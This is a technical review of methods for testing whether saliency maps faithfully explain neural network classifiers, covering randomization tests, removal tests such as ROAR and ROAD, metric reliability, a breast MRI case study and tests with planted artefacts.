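
- In one, they deleted the bottom half of every second digit on average, and a network had to say whether a digit was whole.
- In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the addition and another had to name the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy.
- In the third, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first of two groups of classes, so the network could ignore the baboon. It reached about 77% accuracy.

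On the first task, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained and random networks clearly differed. On the other two, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, while the random network's maps looked different. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass the test, but that it may be too weak to help choose between them.

The evidence consists of example maps, without measurements, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the learned weights. It doesn't show that the method explains why the model chose one class over another. A baboon was never the right answer in the third task, so the trained filters may have learned to suppress baboons, whichever class the map was for. This would fit Nie and colleagues' theory that trained filters remove parts of the image that guided backpropagation would otherwise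 recover.

Also, even if the objection is correct, the maps are of little help in finding faults in a digit classifier. If the correct maps for a trained and a random network do look alike on digits, the method is not wrong, but a user still can't tell from the maps that the network has learned nothing.

### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, question how much randomization destroys. Five of the six researchers had helped develop LRP, which, like guided backpropagation, does poorly on the test. But they noticed that both methods did better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding patches of a photograph that lowered the output when blurred. Such removal scores have their own weaknesses, but the two kinds of test disagreed so strongly that the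 researchers looked for a reason.

Cascading randomization starts at the top of the network, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the procedure. At each stage, we can write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the part that is still trained and g is the random part above it. If φ ignores some pixel, no choice of g can make that pixel matter, and a faithful map should give it a score of zero before and after. When Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 from the 12th layer upwards, the LRP maps still gave little weight to the surface of a lake and to grass, and still marked the outline of a fish.

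Strong activations also tend to keep their larger effect when g is randomized. Suppose one channel of φ has the value 10 and another has the value 1. If g multiplies each by a random weight drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the weak channel has the larger effect only when its weight is more than ten times the size of the other, which happens about 6% of the time. Binder and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a single unit. The tendency weakens when there are many weak channels. A hundred channels with the value 1 together outweigh the single strong one half the time. But in three trained image networks, Binder and colleagues estimated that weak activations would rarely outweigh strong ones.

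Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output. Randomizing the layer leaves the copy intact. In one such 34-layer network, Binder and colleagues found that the logits before and after randomizing one layer were still clearly correlated. The LRP map barely changed, and most of it came from the skip connection. A completely different map would have been misleading, because the network had changed only partly.

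All three effects occur only while some trained layers remain beneath the random ones. Adebayo and colleagues continued until every layer was random, and guided backpropagation still gave the same map. The argument therefore explains why a faithful map might change slowly during the cascade, but not why it would stay the same at the end.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomized the layers in the opposite order, from the bottom up, starting with the layer that receives the pixels. In both orders, the first step reduced accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. But for every method tested, the maps changed faster from the bottom up. Maps from guided backpropagation and the positive-share version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected from the top down, changed visibly from the bottom up.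 The ranking of the methods changed only slightly. Both orders end with a fully random network, so comparing maps from only the original and final networks avoids the choice of order.

Randomizing a single layer can be even less informative. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the test to a method for explaining how far apart a model places two inputs. When one layer alone was randomized, the maps from before and after had a rank correlation of 0.92, but the correlations in both cascades never exceeded 0.30.

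### Noise and the measure of similarity

A noisy map can look sensitive to the weights when it isn't. Suppose that a map consists of a fixed picture of the image's edges, with a variance of 1 across pixels, plus fresh noise with variance v each time the weights change. The correlation between the maps before and after randomization is then

1 / (1 + v)

Without noise, the similarity between the maps before and after randomization is 1, so the method plainly fails the test. With v = 4, the similarity is 0.2, which looks like a pass even though the only meaningful part of the map hasn't changed.

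Binder and colleagues prove that this weakness affects the standard measures. In each small window of the two maps, structural similarity (SSIM) contains the factor

(2σ(AB) + C) / (σ(A)² + σ(B)² + C)

where σ(AB) is the covariance of the two maps, σ(A)² and σ(B)² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero, so the factor is close to zero. Unless the maps are negatively related, no other pair with the same variances can do better. Similar results hold for rank correlation and for the average squared difference. Since gradients of ReLU networks behave much like noise, gradient methods have an advantage in any ranking based on these measures.

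Hedström and colleagues proposed two new versions of the test. One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test), averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing the maps. In the example above, averaging 50 independent draws would cut v from 4 to 0.08, raise the correlation to 0.93 and expose the fixed picture. In their experiments, the gradient and SmoothGrad did worse on this version, while results for guided backpropagation and the positive-share version of LRP hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on an 18-layer network, so noise that this averaging can remove accounts for only a small part of the gap.

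However, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge, users see the noisy map, so a test result for a smoothed version may not apply to what they see.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins, calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase after full randomization:

[ξ(random) − ξ(original)] / ξ(original), with ξ = −[p1·log p1 + p2·log p2 + ...]

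where each p is the share of pixels in one bin. Entropy is low when most pixels fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. Maps made of random numbers gain little, because they are just as disordered before randomization.

However, a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomization changes a map from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), the entropy stays the same and the test score is zero, even though the map now marks a different pixel. This version therefore detects only changes in entropy and can miss other changes to the map.

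Efficient MPRT also reversed the original test's ranking by placing guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, though no method was best on every task. Maps of random numbers, included as a control, did worse than under the original test, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each scored slightly below them in some settings.

Hedström and colleagues evaluated the randomization tests by measuring whether each test's results stayed steady under slight changes to the inputs or weights and responded to drastic ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. One of the new versions had the highest average in all 16 settings, but its lead was often smaller than the variation between runs, and the best score was only 0.74.

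Another measure, cosine similarity, is misleading for smooth maps without negative scores. For example, (5, 6) and (6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank the two inputs in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) used cosine similarity to test the built-in maps of an image classifier. After full randomization, the similarity between the original and new maps was still 0.963, close to the maximum of 1, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

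### Text and object detection

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, asked whether the findings for images apply to text. They compared integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline. For Inception, an image network, removing this multiplication roughly halved the SSIM after randomization. For BERT, a text network they trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, randomization produced maps unrelated to the originals with either version, with a median cosine similarity near zero.

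They attribute the difference to how a text map scores each word. The network represents a word as a long list of numbers, and the map adds up the scores of those numbers to get the word's score. After randomization, positive and negative scores largely cancel, and the list has no visible shape like a bird's outline.

However, part of the contrast may come from the measures, because the researchers used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they applied a rank correlation to the image maps, it also fell to about zero as soon as the top layer was random. It is therefore safer to conclude that the input image stays visible in its saliency map than that integrated gradients depend more on the weights in text models than in image models.

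Object detectors give another reason for caution. They find several objects in a photograph and draw a box around each. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. They judged by eye how the maps changed, using criteria such as whether the random detector's map still resembled an edge drawing. The highest possible score was 7:

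| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. But EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation is the same as the gradient on that detector, and its score of 7 is another score for the gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised SSIM even when the pattern moved. The study used only 15 images. It describes Faster R-CNN as failing the test but also says that every explanation method passes, and either reading is possible because there is no agreed threshold.

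### Passing with an uninformative map

A saliency method could pass both randomization tests almost perfectly without ever using the image or the network's output. For example, it could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and fill the map with the resulting numbers. The same network would always produce the same map, but changing any weight would change the whole map. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for its intended task.

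Keeping the signs of the scores doesn't solve this. If the same generator chose a plus or minus sign for each pixel of an edge detector's output, the signed rank correlation after randomization would be near zero, but the bird would look the same in a picture of the absolute scores.

A more serious attempt to pass is Competitive Gradient times Input (CGI), the method that Gupta and Arora (2019) introduced in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. It calculates gradient times input for every class. A pixel keeps its score for the chosen class only if that score is positive and the highest of all the classes, or negative and the lowest. Otherwise its score becomes zero. With "tabby" as the chosen class:

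| Score for "tabby" | Score for "tiger cat" | Score for "dog" | Score in the CGI map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The second pixel supports "tabby" but supports "tiger cat" more, so Gupta and Arora treat it as irrelevant to "tabby". In their experiments with VGG-19, a network with 19 weight layers, the gradient times input map still showed the bird whichever layer they randomized. The CGI map went almost blank when any layer was randomized. On a network trained with shuffled MNIST labels, CGI also removed the outline of the digit. Applying the same competition to LRP made the bird fainter but didn't remove it completely.

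The blank maps follow from the number of classes. With random weights, every class is equally likely to have the highest score for a pixel, so Gupta and Arora put the chance that the pixel survives at 1/k for k classes. But the chosen class can also win with the lowest negative score, which makes the chance

2·(1 − 0.5^k) / k

With 1,000 classes, this is 0.2%, and the map is indeed almost blank. With ten classes it is 20%, and with two it is 75%, so the map of a random yes-or-no network would still show most of the image.

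Passing the test doesn't make the scores more faithful either. For example, if a model has logits 2·x1 and 0, CGI gives x1 a score of 2 for the first class at x1 = 1. Subtracting 3·x1 from both logits leaves every probability unchanged but changes x1's scores for the two classes to −1 and −3. Because the first class's score is negative but not the lowest, CGI sets it to zero, even though x1 is the only input that affects the decision. Comparing a pixel's scores across classes is sensible, but CGI's scores can still change when the same function is added to every logit.

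Gupta and Arora call for tests that disrupt the network less. Replacing a whole layer with random numbers is such a large change that a saliency rule can pass the test without being sensitive to the smaller faults a developer might want to find.

### The test after the objections

Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues found that randomization changed the maps from every method they tested to some extent, so all of them pass by this standard, including guided backpropagation. Used this way, the test rules out only methods that ignore the model completely, such as an edge detector.

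A randomization test can show more if the experimenter adds a control. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and Taly used the products of a digit image and random numbers. For other methods, comparing the maps of two random networks would provide a similar control. If those maps are as similar to each other as each is to the trained network's map, their similarity to the trained network's map is not evidence that any learned information survived randomization.

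Recent papers apply the test in ways that are hard to compare. *P-TAME* (2025) reports a pass based on a sharp drop in SSIM, which noise can lower. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers and subtracts the absolute correlation from 1, so a map with every sign reversed would count as unchanged. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) resets only the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16. Only SSIM showed a change in the maps from the paper's own method, and the paper treats the test as a complementary check because of the objections by Binder and colleagues.

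*Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM for a similar reason, which is that structure from the input can survive top-down randomization. But it compares the maps after randomizing every layer, so no trained layers remain to preserve that structure. It keeps the rank correlation, which noise can also lower.

Even excellent results can be hard to interpret. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) found that Grad-CAM's scores on the original, Smooth and Efficient versions of MPRT were all zero or very small. The paper counts low scores as good on all three, but concludes that the tests are unsuitable for Grad-CAM rather than that Grad-CAM is nearly perfect. Hedström and colleagues, however, defined high scores as good for Efficient MPRT.

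The objections weaken the original verdict on guided backpropagation but don't overturn it for someone who wants to know why a network chose a class. The altered tasks showed that the method does depend on the trained filters. The stronger evidence against the method is that its maps barely changed when Nie and colleagues kept the trained network but explained a different class. That comparison involves no random weights, so the objections about damaged networks and surviving layers don't apply.

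## Testing a map by removing what it marks

Unlike a randomization test, which changes the network, a removal test changes the image. The experimenter deletes the parts that a map ranks highest and checks whether the output falls further than it would if other parts were deleted.

### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues first ran such a test on black-and-white images, switching pixels to the opposite value in order of their scores. This procedure, pixel flipping, doesn't carry over directly to colour photographs, where a pixel has no opposite value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, instead divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the map's scores. Starting from the top, they filled one square after another with random colours until they had replaced 100 squares, or 15.7%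 of the image. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve, which they averaged over all images:

AOPC = [d(0) + d(1) + ... + d(L)] / (L + 1)

where d(k) is the fall in the class's score after k replacements. If the score goes from 10 to 6 to 5, the falls are 0, 4 and 5, and the AOPC is 3.

Samek and colleagues compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, deleting squares in the order given by the gradient map lowered the score less than deleting them in random order. They suggest that the classifier's derivatives were unreliable there because it had learned from a different collection. All five had helped to develop LRP, but they argue that the test doesn't depend on LRP's rule for dividing up the output. They also point out that the gradient measures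 the effect of slight changes, while replacing squares with random colours is a drastic change. A gradient map can therefore have a low AOPC and still show the gradient accurately.

### Deleting, inserting and keeping

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) deleted pixels from an image, starting with those the saliency map ranked highest, and plotted the probability the model gave to a class. A small area under this deletion curve is good because it means the probability fell early. They also plotted an insertion curve, which starts from an image without the original detail and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

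Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four on-off inputs, which is small enough to draw both curves by hand. Its score is 20 with all the inputs on and 0 with fewer than two on. The areas below are calculated by joining the points with straight lines and giving the whole process a width of 1.

| Attributions | Score as inputs are deleted | Area (low is good) | Score as inputs are inserted | Area (high is good) |
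|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 20, 8, 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 0, 0, 1, 19, 20 | 7.5 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 20, 17, 5, 0, 0 | 8 | 0, 0, 7, 19, 20 | 9 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 20, 18, 1, 0, 0 | 7.25 | 0, 0, 6, 17, 20 | 8.25 |

The two curves rank the three maps in opposite orders. The map (12, 3, 2, 1) lists the effect of switching off each input alone, so it is this model's occlusion map, and its deletion curve necessarily has the steepest possible first step. But when only its two highest-ranked inputs, 1 and 2, are on, the score is just 1.

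Both curves depend only on the order of the scores. The attributions (4, 3, 2, 1) would produce the same curves as (12, 3, 2, 1), so neither curve tests whether the sizes of the scores are right.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper on another attribution method, gives as a reason to prefer deletion that the first images in a deletion test stay close to the original, while an insertion test starts far from it. It also reports that sharply focused maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion.

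For text, Jay DeYoung and colleagues defined a similar pair of measures for a rationale, a set of words that supposedly explains a prediction. As Shanklin and colleagues write them, with s for the probability of the predicted class:

comprehensiveness = s(whole text) − s(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = s(whole text) − s(rationale alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on it, and a low sufficiency score, because it supports the prediction almost as well as the whole text does. A rationale can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as x1 does in the small network at B, where both inputs are 1 and the output is saturated. Removing x1 leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible value for this network. Keeping only x1 also leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. A film review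 that uses both "dull" and "tedious" could give the same result for either word.

### Damage and retraining

The main objection to removal tests is that the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike the training data.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced with the average colour, the accuracy of a 50-layer network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in this way, reached 63.5%. Most of the information about the class was therefore still in the photographs, and the fall to 0.5% came largely from the damage rather than from lost information.

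Comparing a map against random deletion accounts for how much of the image is removed, but not for the pattern of removal. Classifiers are sensitive to edges, and deleting scattered pixels creates many small edges, while deleting a solid block creates only a few long ones.

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). They computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained networks from scratch on the altered training images, five times for each setting, and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. If a map finds the informative pixels, accuracy should fall steeply. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the network being explained.

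They ran the test on ImageNet, on Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and on Food 101 (photographs of dishes). With 90% of the pixels replaced, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
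| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than ranking pixels at random. Guided backpropagation was slightly better than random when 10% of the pixels were removed, but worse by the time 30% were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on two of the collections. After the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed, accuracy was 65.0% on Birdsnap and 83.1% on Food 101, almost the same as with nothing removed.

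The two successful methods also start from gradients at noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance, so both discard the sign.

Part of the gap comes from the signs of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels in each basic map from the most positive score to the most negative, so pixels with large negative scores came last and were kept. When they squared the scores first, which gives the same ranking as ignoring their signs, the basic methods did slightly better than random. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues ignore signs, so the failure in the table doesn't apply directly to them.

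A reverse experiment, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest to test whether the kept pixels are sufficient, fits this account. On Birdsnap, new networks reached 64.6% accuracy with only SmoothGrad's top 10% of pixels and about the same with its bottom 10%, probably because strongly positive and strongly negative pixels both lie on the bird. Networks given VarGrad's top 10% reached only 55.0%, although VarGrad had done best in the removal test.

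### What a new network measures

ROAR avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images by training a new one, but the maps explain the original network's decisions. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow. If we remove the snow from all the photographs and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use the muzzle and may be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful map a bad score.

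Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. In the second case, they expect accuracy to fall suddenly once all the pixels carrying that information are removed. This argument supports judging maps favorably for high scores better than it supports judging them unfavorably for low ones. *GANMEX* (2020) interprets ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, rather than how well it explains one model.

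A demonstration by Hooker and colleagues supports that interpretation. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the 12 uninformative features first. With retraining, accuracy held until they started deleting the four informative features. They concluded that retraining had corrected a false result.

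But the fitted model did depend on the 12 features. All 16 features contained noise from a common source, and a model can use features that contain only that noise to subtract it from the others. For example, if x1 = z + n and x2 = n, then x1 − x2 recovers z, even though x2 contains no information about z. A faithful map of a model that computes x1 − x2 must give x2 a high score. In the experiment, a new model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so the other 12 looked irrelevant after retraining.

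### Information in the shape of the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates another weakness of retraining with a simple task. A network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole on the same side. A new network trained on these images can use the hole's position to classify them, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

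They express this in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the shape of the removed region and x′ the altered image:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the removed area. The third would cancel the second if the image did not reveal that shape. But when every removed pixel has the same colour, the image does reveal it, so the third term is zero.

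The leak was large on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Rong and colleagues trained an 18-layer network only on the shapes, without any pixel values. For some maps, the network predicted the class with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the holes less conspicuously. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It also adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognizing the averages.

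Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by deleting the most relevant pixels first and once by deleting the least relevant first. When they filled the deleted pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad came last among four related methods in one ranking and first in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61, and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad came first in both.

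The new filling also made retraining almost unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original network. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR on the same hardware.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a map often improved its ROAR score, and that blurrier maps also tended to do better on ROAD. Blurring uses neither the network nor the data, so it can't add information about how the network decides. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing the paper's own map brought it level with the best methods on ROAR.

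A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours on CIFAR-10. If a map marks scattered pixels, their neighbours still contain most of the deleted information, and ROAD's averaging restores much of it. A blurred map removes whole patches, which are harder to reconstruct. It may therefore be better for choosing which pixels to delete without showing more accurately what each pixel contributed. This may also have helped VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects.

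### Testing the tests

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied statistics from psychological testing to removal scores. They treated each image as an examiner who gives the network a set of tests, one for each attribution method, and checked whether the methods ranked in the same order from image to image. They used one network, trained on CIFAR-10, and all 10,000 test images. The methods were the size of the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP, with an edge detector as a control.

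Changing the colour that replaced the removed pixels changed which method scored best. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best with the average colour and DeepSHAP scored best with random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best. The edge detector's good score shows that an unfaithful map can score well on this measure.

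The edge detector does well when the least relevant pixels are replaced first. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this to the low scores it gives large areas of uniform colour, since replacing these areas with the average colour removes little that identifies an object. It does badly when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, because recolouring the pixels along an edge changes the edge's contrast without erasing it.

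To measure agreement between images, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means that the methods rank in the same order on every image, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the metrics was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector.

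Low agreement could occur even with a sound metric, because one method may work better on frogs and another on ships. Tomsett and colleagues did find that scores depended on the class. They say they can't separate the effects of the network, the attribution method and the metric, and that their results show only that such metrics can be unreliable. Even so, a user with one photograph learns little about its map from the method's average score over 10,000 others.

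### A case from breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen examined how such choices affect a medical classifier. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. The classifier was a transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and repeatedly updates each patch's numbers with a weighted average of the other patches' numbers. These weights are called attention. The classifier was only 57% accurate, but it was better at recognizing malignant cases.

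The researchers deleted patches in four ways. Three replaced the patches with another value, which was far below the normal range ("black"), far above it ("white") or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth blocked the patches from the attention averages, so it needed no substitute value. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for four of the methods, averaged over the three classes.

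| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights across layers and adjusts them by gradients, narrowly beat Grad-CAM when the removed patches were replaced with black. Grad-CAM did better when they were replaced with white or with the lowest intensity, and the two tied when attention was blocked. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the 95% confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap in every comparison and HiResCAM is always last.

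The replacement mattered more for how well the test separated good maps from random ones. With black patches, random deletion did almost as well as the best method and slightly better than HiResCAM, because the black value was so far outside the normal range that any deletion disrupted the classifier's output. Blocking attention gave the clearest separation, and the researchers used it for their other comparisons.

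Over the first 30% of deletions, where a lower area is better, Gradient Attention Rollout did best, with 0.110 against 0.117 for Grad-CAM. On insertion, where a higher area is better, Grad-CAM led by 0.637 to 0.621. The confidence intervals overlap here too.

The target class made a much larger difference. Some methods use only attention weights and give the same map for every class. To compare the others with them, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes and ignored the signs of the gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from joint first to last, while Gradient Attention Rollout's rose to 0.409. Plain attention from the last layer scored 0.407. Much of the apparent advantage of the gradient-based methods therefore came from making their maps for the same class whose score the test tracked. The averaging may also have worsened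 Grad-CAM's score for other reasons, and the researchers don't claim it is the best way to make a map independent of class.

Poolpol and colleagues say that the result can also depend on patch size and on whether the test follows the predicted class or the true one. They did not vary either, so the study can't show whether these choices would have changed the ranking.

### What a removal score can support

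A removal score is evidence that, for one network and one way of filling in deleted parts, filling in the marked parts lowers the score of a given class more than filling in the same number of random parts. It doesn't test the sizes of the attributions, and a method's better average score doesn't establish that its map of a particular decision is faithful. Someone who doubts a particular map can delete the region it marks and run the network again. If a clinician's map marks a lesion and blocking those patches leaves the malignant score unchanged, the network did not need the lesion for that decision, although the lesion might still have been sufficient for it.

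The claim is most useful when the deletion matches a change that could really happen. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that explains a refused loan by replacing factors in the application with those of an approved reference applicant. The altered application is still ordinary or nearly ordinary, so unfamiliar inputs are less of a problem than with photographs.

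Even there, the test has to be independent of the method. The bank's procedure uses Shapley values to select the reasons it gives the applicant. One removal test measures the correlation between the fall in the model's score and the share of the stated reasons that have been replaced. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the reasons the procedure selects always score highest on this test, so a lender using the procedure could not rely on the test to find flaws in its explanations.

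## Whether maps reveal a cause that is known in advance

Deleting the region a map marks can show whether the network needed it, but to tell whether the map should have marked something else, someone has to know what the decision was based on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer classifier trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The centre's images show cancer more often, and all of them have a small timestamp in the corner, so a network could learn to predict cancer from the timestamp. A developer who knows about the timestamp can find its effect without a map, by running the network on images with and without it. But maps are supposed to reveal artefacts that nobody has thought of, and in those cases nobody knows what a correct map would mark.

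An experimenter who plants a cause knows what the map should mark. The toxicophores in the mutagenicity study were known to cause mutations in DNA, but the classifier didn't have to use them. The motifs planted in simulated DNA to test DeepLIFT were closer to known causes of the model's predictions, because nothing else in those sequences predicted the label.

### Making a network rely on the planted cause

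Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on artificial images in which the objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would leave the centre blank, and so would score badly on a test that assumes the network uses both. *AttributionLab* therefore designs the network as well as the data, but warns that tests on designed networks alone might be biased.

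*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) relies on the weaker assumption that changing how often a feature occurs in the training data makes it more important to one network than to another. It then checks whether the two networks' maps differ accordingly. Zhou and colleagues object that even this assumption can fail. If the background already predicts the label perfectly, a network can ignore an added object, however well the object predicts the label.

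Their own solution is to make everything else in the image useless for predicting the label. In a two-class task, they keep each image's original label with probability r and switch it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content of the images then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, each new label is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the image shows. The researchers then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. A network that does much better than 50% on new images must be using the watermark, since the chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images by guessing is about 10^−44.

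A network can also use the absence of an artefact. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, an empty top edge is evidence for the negative class, and a faithful map may mark that edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a score as correct if it falls anywhere an artefact could have been.

### Five artefacts in bird photographs

They trained 100 networks, each to separate two similar bird species, with labels assigned at random and one of five artefacts added to the positive images. The artefacts were a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise and a watermark. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate. For these, the researchers measured the share of the map that fell on the artefact's region:

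Attr% = [sum of |s(i)| over pixels in the region] / [sum of |s(i)| over all pixels]

where s(i) is the score of pixel i. They expected a share near 100%, whatever the size of the region. A map of random numbers would score about the region's share of the image.

None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of the total score in the artefact's region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, so the average pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as much as the average pixel outside it. This is much better than random, but a viewer who didn't know about the artefact would still see nearly a third of the total score elsewhere.

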